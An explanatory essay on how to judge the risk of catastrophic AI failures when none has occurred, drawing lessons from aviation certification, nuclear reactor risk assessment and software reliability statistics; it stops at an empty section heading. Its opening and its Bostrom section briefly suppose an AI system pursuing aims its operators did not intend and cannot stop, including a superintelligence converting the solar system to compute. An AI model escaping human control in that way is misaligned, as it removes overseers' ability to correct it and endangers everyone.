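# Learning About Catastrophic AI Failures Before Any Has Happened: What Can Replace an Accident Record

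## What an accident record supplies, and when there is none

An airline regulator can estimate how dangerous flying is by dividing the number of crashes over some period by the number of flights. The same method does not work for catastrophic failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning failures whose harm would be very large and possibly irreversible. None has happened, so the calculation gives a risk of zero, which hardly anyone believes is the true risk. The people who build and regulate these systems still have to decide how much danger to accept, so they have to rely on other evidence, such as near misses, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, simulation, statistical extrapolation and expert judgement.

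People use the term "catastrophic AI failure" for roughly three kinds of event. The first is large-scale misuse, such as somebody building a biological weapon with an AI system's help. The second is loss of human control, where a system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. The third is the failure of something many lives depend on, such as a power grid, while AI is running it.

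### Failure, exposure and rate

A technology fails when it does not do what its users need. Most failures hurt nobody, and an accident record includes only those that caused harm (deaths, injuries, ruined property) and were counted and investigated. The record also has to include the exposure, the number of opportunities for failure. Exposure is measured in flights for airliners, miles for cars, conversations for chatbots, and reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) for nuclear plants. Dividing the number of accidents by the exposure gives the accident rate.

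Suppose one airline has had four crashes in 20 million flights and a smaller rival has had one crash in 1 million. The large airline has had more crashes, but its rate is only one in 5 million flights, so a flight with the rival looks five times as dangerous. The rival's rate is much less certain, though, because it is based on a single crash and would have been zero if that aeroplane had landed safely.

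A long record makes it possible to estimate how often dams fail. In *Science and Its Limits* (1986), the American physicist Alvin Weinberg estimated that a dam has around a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, based on many hundreds of thousands of dam-years. At that rate, the record must contain tens of failures, enough to make the estimate fairly dependable.

### Four things people learn from accidents

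A record of this kind supplies *frequency*, as with the dams, but also *discovery* and *correction*. Discovery means finding causes nobody foresaw. The wreckage of an airliner, for example, may lead investigators to a crack in a part that no engineer had thought to inspect. Correction means testing whether a fix worked. If airlines replace the cracked part and no aeroplane breaks up in the same way over many millions of later flights, the fix probably worked.

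The last function of an accident record is *checking* earlier predictions, as happened in the nuclear industry. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the median probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Weinberg recounted in 1986 that the core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came after only about 700 reactor-years of operation by reactors of that general type. If the study's median was right, the chance of a melt that early was about 1 in 30. Weinberg added that the Three Mile Island reactor differed from the ones in the study, and that with hindsight this could explain most of the gap between the prediction and what happened.

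A substitute for an accident record may serve some of these functions and not others. A method can be good at finding unforeseen causes but very poor at estimating how often they will cause accidents. It can also produce a precise-looking frequency that nobody can check.

### Rare, unprecedented and irreversible failures

Writers on risk often call a failure "rare" but mean different things by it. A small probability alone does not make an event remarkable. Uppuluri's *Rare Events*, a review for nuclear safety from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, repeats an old example from bridge. The chance of being dealt any particular hand of 13 cards is about 1 in 635 billion, yet every deal produces hands this unlikely.

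The right method for learning from accidents depends on how many cases there are. Uppuluri reports a scheme by a contributor named Morlat, in which many observations allow ordinary data analysis and a moderate number allow statistical inference. For only a few, Morlat recommended Bayesian methods, which start from a prior estimate and adjust it as each case comes in. For none, he had no statistical method to offer and turned to the theory of decisions under uncertainty, which concerns how to choose when there are no data for estimating the odds.

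A rare failure is one of a known kind that seldom happens, so its causes are familiar but its rate is uncertain. Weinberg put both Three Mile Island and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India in this category. Engineers understood well how each accident had unfolded, but could estimate its likelihood with much less confidence. He contrasted these accidents with road deaths, which are so numerous that statisticians could predict the total for 1986 very well.

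An unprecedented failure is a kind of failure that has never happened, so its causes may be unknown as well as its rate. More years of use steadily improve the estimate of a rare failure's rate, but they help much less with an unprecedented failure, because nobody can be sure that the conditions for it have occurred.

The line between them is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A classification by Freudenthal, which Uppuluri also reports, separates rare events that are combinations of ordinary ones from rare events that are simple in themselves and recur at intervals longer than anyone can observe. Engineers can study the combinations through their parts. A reactor accident that has never happened may still consist of a stuck valve, a pump that does not start and an operator who misreads a signal, all of which have happened many times. Engineers have only circumstantial evidence and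 physical modelling for the simple events. The collapse of an AI-run power grid is only partly unprecedented in this sense, because grids and software both have long histories of failing, but permanent loss of control over a machine has fewer familiar parts.

Irreversibility is a separate matter, because it concerns what people can do after a failure. When an airliner crashes from a cause never seen before, the failure is unprecedented, but people can still investigate it and repair other aircraft. The impact of a very large asteroid would be a familiar kind of event, yet there might be nobody left to correct anything. When a failure is irreversible in this strong sense, people discover the problem too late to act on it and have no second case on which to try a correction. The hardest AI scenarios are both unprecedented and irreversible, and in arguing about them it is a mistake to treat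 evidence that would help with one difficulty as an answer to the other.

### Weinberg's trans-science

Nuclear engineers faced the problem of a missing accident record half a century ago. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Weinberg called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was the effect of low doses of radiation on mutation in mice. High-dose experiments had shown how much radiation doubles the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies had accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. Weinberg estimated that confirming this increase directly, at the 95 per cent confidence level, would require about 8 billion mice.

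His other leading example was the catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate its probability by drawing a tree of plausible accidents, where each branch starts with the failure of a particular component. They often know from testing how reliable the components are, so they can calculate an overall probability. Weinberg took one in ten million per reactor-year as a typical result, and he thought such calculations "obviously suspect" for two reasons. First, the probability is too small to measure, since a direct test would mean something like building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. (Even that would produce only one accident on average, with a little over a one-in-three chance of producing none.) Second, nobody can prove the tree includes every way a reactor can fail.

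The objection about missing branches is more damaging because no amount of component testing could answer it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, later made the general point that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability given that the argument behind it is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analysis puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has overlooked something serious, in which case the true figure is 1 in 1,000. That possible oversight contributes 1 in a million to the overall risk, which is eleven times the calculated risk and comes almost entirely from the chance of a mistake.

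Weinberg also noted that a system's size affects whether its makers can learn from a prototype. Makers of jet engines build a full-scale prototype and fix its faults there or on the early production models. Nobody builds a trial version of the Aswan Dam, and because such a dam may last a century, it would make little sense to wait for a trial version to show its weaknesses. AI systems are only partly like jet engines. A developer can run the finished model any number of times before release, but cannot build a prototype of the society that will use it.

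His remedy was to have scientists first answer every part of a question that science can answer. The rest would go to an adversary procedure, such as a licensing hearing where each side can cross-examine the other, and to politics where it depends on values. This is a sensible way to settle who should decide, but it helps much less in judging what the indirect evidence is worth. A hearing is no better than a laboratory at identifying the sequences missing from an accident tree.

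Harvey Brooks (1972) made a different criticism in a letter replying to Weinberg, which *Minerva* printed under the same title. He argued that Weinberg had mixed questions that scientific institutions can never answer with questions they cannot answer yet. This distinction matters in practice for AI when nobody can tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. The cause may be immature methods, in which case the remedy is research. If instead the only decisive test would be the catastrophe itself, better methods could narrow the uncertainty but never supply that test.

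By 1986 Weinberg himself had come to argue that a risk calculation could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful, above all for comparing two similar designs. If two reactors are nearly identical, but one has two auxiliary systems for supplying cooling water and the other has one, the ratio of their risks depends only on that difference. Engineers can estimate this ratio far better than either reactor's absolute risk. The calculation also helps them find deficiencies, and Weinberg argued that correcting these makes a reactor safer even if nobody can say by how much. He saw no alternative to operating experience for determining the absolute risk: "time, so to speak, annihilates uncertainty". This approach works only if a society can tolerate the accidents that may happen while it gains that experience.

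### Bostrom on trial and error

Some people in the nuclear industry had already doubted that waiting was acceptable. Wolf Häfele, a German reactor physicist, observed in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973) that engineers normally learn about the conditions they failed to anticipate by building something, seeing it go wrong and building it better. He argued that they could not learn reactor safety this way because the consequences would reach too far. Instead, they test pressure vessels, pumps and control rods separately. But to predict how the whole plant will behave, they must assume how the parts interact, and they may be wrong. Testing larger units reveals more about the interactions, but the results apply less generally. Even a trial of the entire plant establishes only that one plant worked at one place and time. Häfele called this condition "hypotheticality" and expected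 arguments within it to remain inconclusive.

He was describing a lesson that nobody should have to learn from an accident, though the nuclear industry did learn from one at Three Mile Island. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered disasters from which no one could learn. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of his examples was a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to do it. He argued that people developed their habits and institutions for handling danger through repeated disasters, such as epidemics, road accidents and wars, by seeing what happened, limiting the damage and doing better the next time. An existential disaster allows no second attempt, so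 he concluded that societies must foresee the threat and pay for prevention before any disaster shows the need, because waiting for one "might itself be the end".

This is hard to dispute for the terminal event itself, and close to true by definition. Bostrom further concluded that humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet where life had survived, however many other planets it had died out on.

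The argument is least complete on foresight. Bostrom's direct method for estimating the danger was to list the ways things could go wrong, give each a probability and add them up, which has the same weakness as the accident tree. He knew this, and put "something unforeseen" on his lists. He also used a few indirect arguments, such as what the absence of visible alien civilisations might imply, and concluded that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, a figure he called his subjective opinion. Without an accident record to check forecasts against, the argument gives readers no way to tell whose estimates deserve weight.

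No one could learn from a disaster that ended humanity, but people may still learn from smaller ones. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that impacts by small meteors help astronomers estimate the probability of one that would destroy the species, though he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. The meteor case works because the same physics governs small rocks and large ones. People disagree about whether weaker AI systems are similarly informative about stronger ones.

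## How airliners and reactors got their risk numbers

Aviation and nuclear power both work with very small probabilities, but they arrived at them differently. Aviation regulators started from a count of real crashes, and an aircraft manufacturer has to show that certain failures will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nuclear engineers had almost no serious accidents to count, so they built their figures up from the failure rates of parts. A reactor's designers may calculate one core melt in several million years of operation.

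### One in a billion

The aviation figure comes from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance on rule 25.1309 for aircraft equipment and systems, gives the derivation in an appendix.

British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that failures in an aeroplane's systems, such as hydraulics or electrical power, caused 10 per cent of these accidents. They reasoned that a new aeroplane should do no worse, so the probability of a severe accident from all its systems together should be below one in 10 million per flight hour.

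Nobody could tell whether an aeroplane met this limit until engineers had analysed every system and added up the results. To avoid that task, the regulators assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic "failure conditions", such as the loss of all hydraulic power. Sharing the limit equally among the 100 gave each a maximum of one in a billion per flight hour:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

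Some of these steps are much better founded than others. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, cites "historical evidence" for the accident rate but states that the 100 conditions were assumed "arbitrarily". The starting accident rate also varies between accounts. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems had been causing four accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators set the target at one to improve on this. That would make the overall accident rate about four per million hours instead of one. Both accounts needed a record of crashes to start from, but they reach the same limit from different rates, so one in a billion is best understood as a round target of roughly the right size.

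Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of ever occurring in that fleet. This fits the FAA's verbal standard, under which nobody should expect a catastrophic failure condition in the entire operating life of a type. But if the type had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would have about nine accidents from them.

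The FAA uses "catastrophic" more narrowly than people do when discussing AI. It means a failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The agency does not accept a calculated probability alone as proof of safety, and it generally forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Even a calculated probability of one in a billion is insufficient if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. Under the JAA guidance, a part's record of never having failed in a particular way could "never be enough" to show that it would not.

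Engineers also need counts for the smaller parts of the calculation. To work out the chance that a stall warning fails when pilots need it, they must know how often aircraft come close to stalling (losing lift from the wings). The FAA lists a rate for actual stalls of one per 100,000 flights, based on in-service observation, and another of five per 100 million from NLR, a Dutch aerospace laboratory. The two differ by a factor of 200, so a calculated risk can depend heavily on which count an engineer uses.

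The JAA left software out of the numerical method because nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left in a finished program. It required manufacturers to follow a disciplined development process instead. The FAA still accepts this approach for systems too complex to test exhaustively, and expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. So even with its long accident record, aviation has no accepted way to assign a failure rate to software, the part of an aeroplane that most resembles an AI system.

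### A reactor's number, built from its parts

American officials wanted a similar figure for reactors long before they had a method to produce one. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and put the chance of the worst accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. In the 1960s, a contractor with limited operating data could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million down to one in 10 quadrillion. Even the highest estimate in that range was 200,000 times lower than the contractor's figure. The commission's regulatory staff considered the results useless.

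The commission then recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger effort. Nearly 60 experts worked on the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), whose core-melt estimate Weinberg later compared with Three Mile Island. It was the first probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant, and a much more thorough version of the accident-tree calculations that Weinberg had doubted in 1972. The study used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes.

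Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. A 1963 example, which Wellock reproduces, applies the method to a household water heater. A gas flame heats the tank until a temperature sensor alerts a controller, which closes the gas valve. If the sensor, controller or gas valve fails, the water keeps heating, and a relief valve should open to release the pressure. The tank bursts only if the relief valve sticks *and* at least one of the other parts has failed. The tree reduces to F = A × (B + C + D), where F is the burst tank, A is a stuck relief valve, and B, C and D are the other failures.

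Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sensor, controller and gas valve each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is then about 3 in 100. If the relief valve sticks one time in 1,000, the tank has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of bursting that year.

An event tree for the same heater begins with the overheating, which has a probability of 3 in 100 per year. At the first fork, the relief valve either opens or sticks, and if it sticks the tank bursts. The next fork is whether somebody is standing beside the tank. If the chance of that is 1 in 10, the branch ending in an injury has a probability of 3 in a million per year. In the reactor study, the event trees laid out the accident sequences and the fault trees supplied the probabilities for many of the forks.

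Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose limescale has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of jamming both the sensor and the relief valve, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance of a burst tank then rises to about 13 in 100,000, more than four times the earlier answer, although each part is almost as reliable as before.

Common causes were important in a dispute that began in 1969 over whether reactors might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

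Critics attacked WASH-1400's data, calculations and comparisons with other risks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study in January 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island restored much of the study's credibility, because Rasmussen's team had identified important weaknesses that led to the accident. Lévêque (2013) notes in *The risk of a major nuclear accident* that the team had drawn attention to small leaks in the cooling system, which engineers had largely disregarded, and to operators' ability to stop an accident or make it worse. The team had found these causes by calculation before they appeared in the accident record, but the accident provided much less evidence about whether the calculated frequency was right.

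### Calculated and observed core melts

By 2013, Lévêque had counted 11 partial or total core melts in about 14,400 reactor-years, or roughly one per 1,300 reactor-years. Risk assessments typically gave between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000, so the observed rate was 8 to 76 times the calculated one.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as an accident. Lévêque used a list by the physicist Thomas Cochran that includes the melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and five earlier or less famous ones in the United States, Britain and France. Three more happened at Fukushima in 2011. Cochran left out research reactors, such as the one that melted down in Idaho in 1961, but included experimental and gas-cooled designs that differ greatly from most reactors now running. Lévêque acknowledged that, strictly speaking, a "major accident" also requires a massive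 release of radioactive material after the melt. The table shows how the rate changes with the count over the same 14,400 reactor-years.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Every core melt, by reactor | 11 | 1,300 |
| Every core melt, with Fukushima as one event | 9 | 1,600 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, by reactor | 5 | 2,900 |
| The same three, as single events | 3 | 4,800 |
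| Chernobyl and Fukushima only, as single events | 2 | 7,200 |

The shorter accident lists are slightly too favourable to the industry. Anyone who excludes accidents at the old gas-cooled reactors should also exclude those reactors' years of operation, which would raise the rate again. A count of only large releases should be compared with the calculated rate of releases rather than of core melts. A 1995 European study cited by Lévêque assumed that 1 in 5 core melts would lead to a release, which put releases at about one per 100,000 reactor-years. Two large releases in 14,400 reactor-years is about 14 times that rate.

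Bad luck could explain some of this. If the true rate were one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 14,400 reactor-years would be about 1 in 6, and the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 50,000. If the true rate were one per 100,000, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 2,200. On the narrowest reasonable count of core melts, then, the record is compatible with the pessimistic end of the calculated range but hardly with the optimistic end.

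Another defence is that the calculations have a margin of uncertainty wide enough to include the observed rate. Lévêque reports that a 1990 appraisal of two reactors at Surry in Virginia gave a 90 per cent chance that the true frequency was between 6.8 in a million and 1.3 in 10,000 per reactor-year. His observed rate is nearly six times this upper limit, but he says it is below the limit because he converted 1.3 in 10,000 to one accident per 769 reactor-years instead of one per 7,700. The range was itself uncertain, because it came from expert judgement.

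Lévêque thought missing scenarios were a better explanation. The earliest assessments covered only faults that began inside the plant, and engineers gradually added earthquakes and floods. At Fukushima, an earthquake knocked out the regional grid, and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. The plant had no electricity supply for 11 days, but safety assessments generally assumed power would return within 24 hours.

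Some of the inputs for known hazards were also badly wrong. Modellers had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at the site at less than one in 50,000 per year. Historical research pointed to six such earthquakes on that coast since the year 869, or about one every 200 years. Japanese villagers had also set stones in the ground, some more than 400 years ago, to mark how far inland tsunamis had come. The modellers did not make enough use of this evidence.

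### Downer's aviation paradox

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, gives a more general reason to distrust such calculations in a 2017 article, "The Aviation Paradox", and a later book, *Rational Accidents* (2024). In the book, he concludes that fully understanding why airliners do not crash should make people doubt the safety of other supposedly ultra-reliable technologies. This is surprising because airliners' good safety record looks like evidence that engineers can calculate extreme reliability.

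Downer's first premise is that tests and models cannot establish reliability at this level. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he explains that engineers who want a system to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours must understand everything significant that might happen to it in that time. For 100,000 hours, they must also understand conditions that are ten times as rare. Each step makes it more likely that they have overlooked something, such as an unusual combination of weather and materials. Direct testing is as impractical here as it was for Weinberg's reactors, since 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for 114 years to complete a billion hours.

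Engineers get round this by using redundancy, which means giving a system several parts that can each do the same job. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how this lets them claim far more reliability than they could ever observe. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in some period, then two independent parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, and engineers can calculate that figure without testing the parts for long enough to observe it. As with the water heater, though, the multiplication relies on the parts being independent, and Downer gives several cases where they were not.

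In 1982 volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747, and the crew restarted them only after descending out of the cloud. Training had taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. The industry had dismissed that possibility, reasoning that any knowledgeable, experienced person would do the same. The JAA used the same test for ruling out a single failure. Redundancy can also create new dangers, because the mechanism that detects a fault and switches to the backup may itself fail.

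Downer then argues that airliners have nevertheless become extraordinarily reliable. He infers from the accident rate that their critical systems go more than a billion hours between failures. Since analysis could not have achieved this by itself, he credits decades of learning from accidents and close calls. Investigators found what the tests had missed, and manufacturers corrected it in later aircraft. This worked because the later aircraft closely resembled the earlier ones. Manufacturers often delayed or gave up attractive new materials and designs, since each one would have made some of the old experience irrelevant.

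Reactors lack both advantages, according to the 2017 article. There are only about 500 of them, their designs vary, and a society cannot accept enough meltdowns to learn from them as aviation learned from crashes. Aviation's figures turned out well because of experience that the calculations did not supply, so their success is no reason to trust the nuclear calculations.

The argument is persuasive about what anyone can know, but a reactor could be as safe as its designers say without anybody being able to prove it. Downer credits aviation's success to experience, but materials, computing and pilot training improved over the same decades as the accident record grew, so it is hard to say how much experience contributed. It probably contributed a lot, because investigators repeatedly found causes that no analysis had included, such as the volcanic ash.

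### The Boeing 737 MAX

If airliners are safe partly because their designs change slowly, an important change to an old design should be dangerous, even in an experienced industry. The 737 MAX is a test of this. Boeing put larger engines on an aircraft family dating from the 1960s, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

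Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation, so it did not classify one as catastrophic. As a result, neither the one-in-a-billion limit nor the ban on single catastrophic failures applied. The critical mistake was the assumption about pilots, which Boeing made before calculating any probabilities.

The case supports Downer's emphasis on stable designs. He observes that regulators scrutinize a new design more closely than a light modification to an old one, but can never define exactly where the line between them falls. The case gives less support to his premise about the limits of testing, because a careful review could have caught the reliance on one sensor. Downer himself attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. He reserves the term "rational accident" for failures whose causes were hidden in the uncertainties of the experts' tests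 and models.

Accident feedback did eventually work, but only after a second crash. Investigators published preliminary findings on the Lion Air accident while the rest of the fleet kept flying. After the Ethiopian crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. In 2020, the US Congress passed a law to reform certification. The FAA carried out one of the law's instructions in its 2024 guidance, which also explains the one-in-a-billion figure, by asking manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

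In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, apparently because crucial bolts were missing, but nobody died. Downer found this worrying because the mistake was so ordinary. He took it as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture had weakened, though he warned against drawing large conclusions from a small sample. If he is right, a long accident record does not keep an industry safe after its members stop doing the expensive work of learning from it.

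### How defenders of reactor assessment reply

Nuclear engineers can answer that their industry has a good deal of experience with the individual parts of a plant. Pumps, valves and diesel generators are numerous and fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Lévêque notes that specialists handle uncertainty carefully when they model, for example, how often a particular type of pump breaks down. This experience answers Downer's objection about the reliability of parts, but only partly answers the objection about parts failing together, as the DC-10's hydraulics and Fukushima's generators did.

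Reactor operators also share what they learn. The American industry set up an institute for this purpose after Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide formed an association after Chernobyl. The US regulator examines both serious accidents and their precursors. The industry can therefore find and correct faults that happen at many plants without waiting for a meltdown, but this provides little direct evidence about how often the full sequence of failures leading to a meltdown will occur.

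The best reply is that critics misunderstand what the assessments are for. Lévêque argues that they are mainly for finding a plant's weakest points and deciding what to improve first, and that people's obsession with a single final number has obscured this. Weinberg had defended the calculations on similar grounds. WASH-1400's finding about small leaks shows that assessments can be used this way.

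This defence is convincing within its limits, but manufacturers and operators also publish the totals. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, found that the average calculated core-melt frequency of US reactors had fallen by a factor of five since the early 1990s. For the EPR, a newer French design, the manufacturer calculated 2.7 core melts per 10 million reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 500 reactors would average one melt about every 7,400 years, so no accident record will test this figure in any useful time.

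Lévêque recommends combining calculations with observations and revising the risk estimate whenever something new happens. This method cannot give a probability for a scenario that nobody has listed, so he also wants protections that do not depend on the calculation, such as several independent barriers and walls built for worse floods than any on record.

### When accident feedback works

Aviation learned so much from accidents partly because it had many aircraft. A large fleet builds up flight hours quickly, so even quite rare faults appear while engineers can still use what they learn. People hold enormous numbers of conversations with AI systems, but a conversation counts as exposure to a failure only if that failure could have happened in it. Most conversations give a model no opportunity to seize control of anything, and nobody knows how many to count.

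The aircraft also had *similar designs*. A crack in one airliner was a warning about hundreds of others with the same part, and usually about the next design too. The lessons of Chernobyl were harder to apply elsewhere because most Western reactors had a different design and a strong containment building. AI developers replace their models far more often than manufacturers replace airliner designs, and a new model may lack the old one's faults or have different ones. Long experience with one AI model is therefore weaker evidence about its successor than equally long experience with an airliner would be about the next design.

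A plane crash can kill the people involved, but everyone else survives and can learn from it. A nuclear accident costs society much more than a crash does. Lévêque cites a provisional estimate of about $100 billion for Fukushima and several hundred billion for Chernobyl. The irreversible AI failures described earlier would leave nobody able to learn from them.

Finally, aviation had *open investigation*. Downer stresses that companies had to pay for costly research into failures and close calls and accept findings of fault, both of which organisations tend to resist. Investigators had wreckage and flight recorders to examine, and they published reports that rival manufacturers could read. An AI developer that investigates a failure privately may be able to fix its own system, but other developers will not know to look for the same fault in theirs.

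## What a record without failures proves

The maker of a new system may have only a failure-free record to learn from, meaning a period of use or testing in which nobody observed the failure in question. This record limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. But the limit falls slowly as the record grows, and for catastrophic failures it usually stays far above the rate people would accept.

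### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial of a system has the same probability of failing, p, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the ceiling, a statistician looks for the failure probability at which a perfect run would have been quite surprising. The usual standard for "quite surprising" is a 5 per cent chance:

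(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials without failure put the 95 per cent upper bound at about 3 in 1,000, and a million put it at about 3 in a million. Engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

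The 95 per cent bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the trials without a failure. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound. Nor is the bound an estimate of the failure rate, because systems with different rates can produce the same clean record. A system with no faults will always produce one, but a system that fails once in n trials on average will also get through n trials without a failure 37 per cent of the time.

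In other words, n clean trials are compatible with an average of three failures in the next n. If people hold a billion conversations with a chatbot on its first day and none leads to a disaster, the rule still allows for an average of three disasters on the second day, or thirty if the number of conversations grows tenfold.

All this assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, somebody would notice a failure, and the system stays the same. A red team's trials are not a fair sample, even if they find no failures, because its members choose their inputs deliberately.

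### Testing for one failure in a billion

A Bayesian calculation leads to a similar result that is easier to apply. Suppose an assessor knows so little about a system that every failure rate seems equally plausible, and then watches it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that t hours without failure therefore support only about even odds of another t. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the next hour, 91 per cent for the next 100 hours and 9 per cent for the next 10,000.

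Some customers were demanding extremely high reliability from software. One processor for urban trains had to have a failure probability below one in a trillion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 340 million years of operation without a failure.

Engineers can often test a physical part faster by overloading it. A bridge that holds twice its intended load will almost certainly hold the intended load too. Littlewood and Strigini explained why this does not work for software. Software fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, rather than from too much stress, so a program may handle a very difficult input correctly and then fail on an easy one.

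Developers might instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini gave figures for a command and control system that its developers tested this way. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system was expected to run before failing again, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The system was getting more reliable, but each improvement took proportionally more testing, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it has not is to run the program for a long time again.

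In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. At one failure in a billion hours, a single copy would still take 114,000 years. Budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies, and even after that wait, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

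Butler and Finelli also considered having three versions of a program, written by separate teams, vote on each answer. Suppose each version runs once a second and gives a wrong answer one time in a million. If the versions fail independently, two of them will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Downer's objection to redundancy applies here too, and Butler and Finelli added that testing cannot establish whether the versions fail independently. To show that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need the same impossible amount of testing that the three versions were meant to avoid.

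### What prior arguments add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing begins. There may be a mathematical analysis of its code, a record from similar systems, or evidence that its developers worked carefully. Bayesian methods can combine this knowledge with the test results, but they normally require the assessor to say how plausible every possible failure rate is, and few people could defend such a detailed opinion.

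Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor commits to one or two statements that the evidence supports, considers every detailed opinion consistent with them, and reports the answer from the most pessimistic one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some software must fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Its developers aimed for 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that they succeeded. The most pessimistic reading is that if they succeeded, they only just did, and if they did not, the software is only just worse than the requirement, which makes it hard to tell from good software. After n clean tests, the confidence that the software meets the requirement is then:

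0.9 × 0.9999^n ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident reaches 95 per cent after about 830 clean tests. Starting at 50 per cent, it would take about 3,270, and at 10 per cent about 5,710. A sound prior argument can therefore save a lot of testing, but if the requirement is one in a billion, with the same tenfold margin, an assessor who starts at 90 per cent still needs about 830 million clean tests. One who starts at 95 per cent needs none, but the conclusion then depends entirely on the prior argument being right.

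The assessor's prior opinion also matters more than the even-odds result suggests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case chance that software will handle its next m demands after it has handled the first k. If the assessor commits to no prior opinion, their formula gives a worst case of zero, however large k is. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds depend on the prior opinion that every failure rate is equally plausible.

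### When tests are not independent

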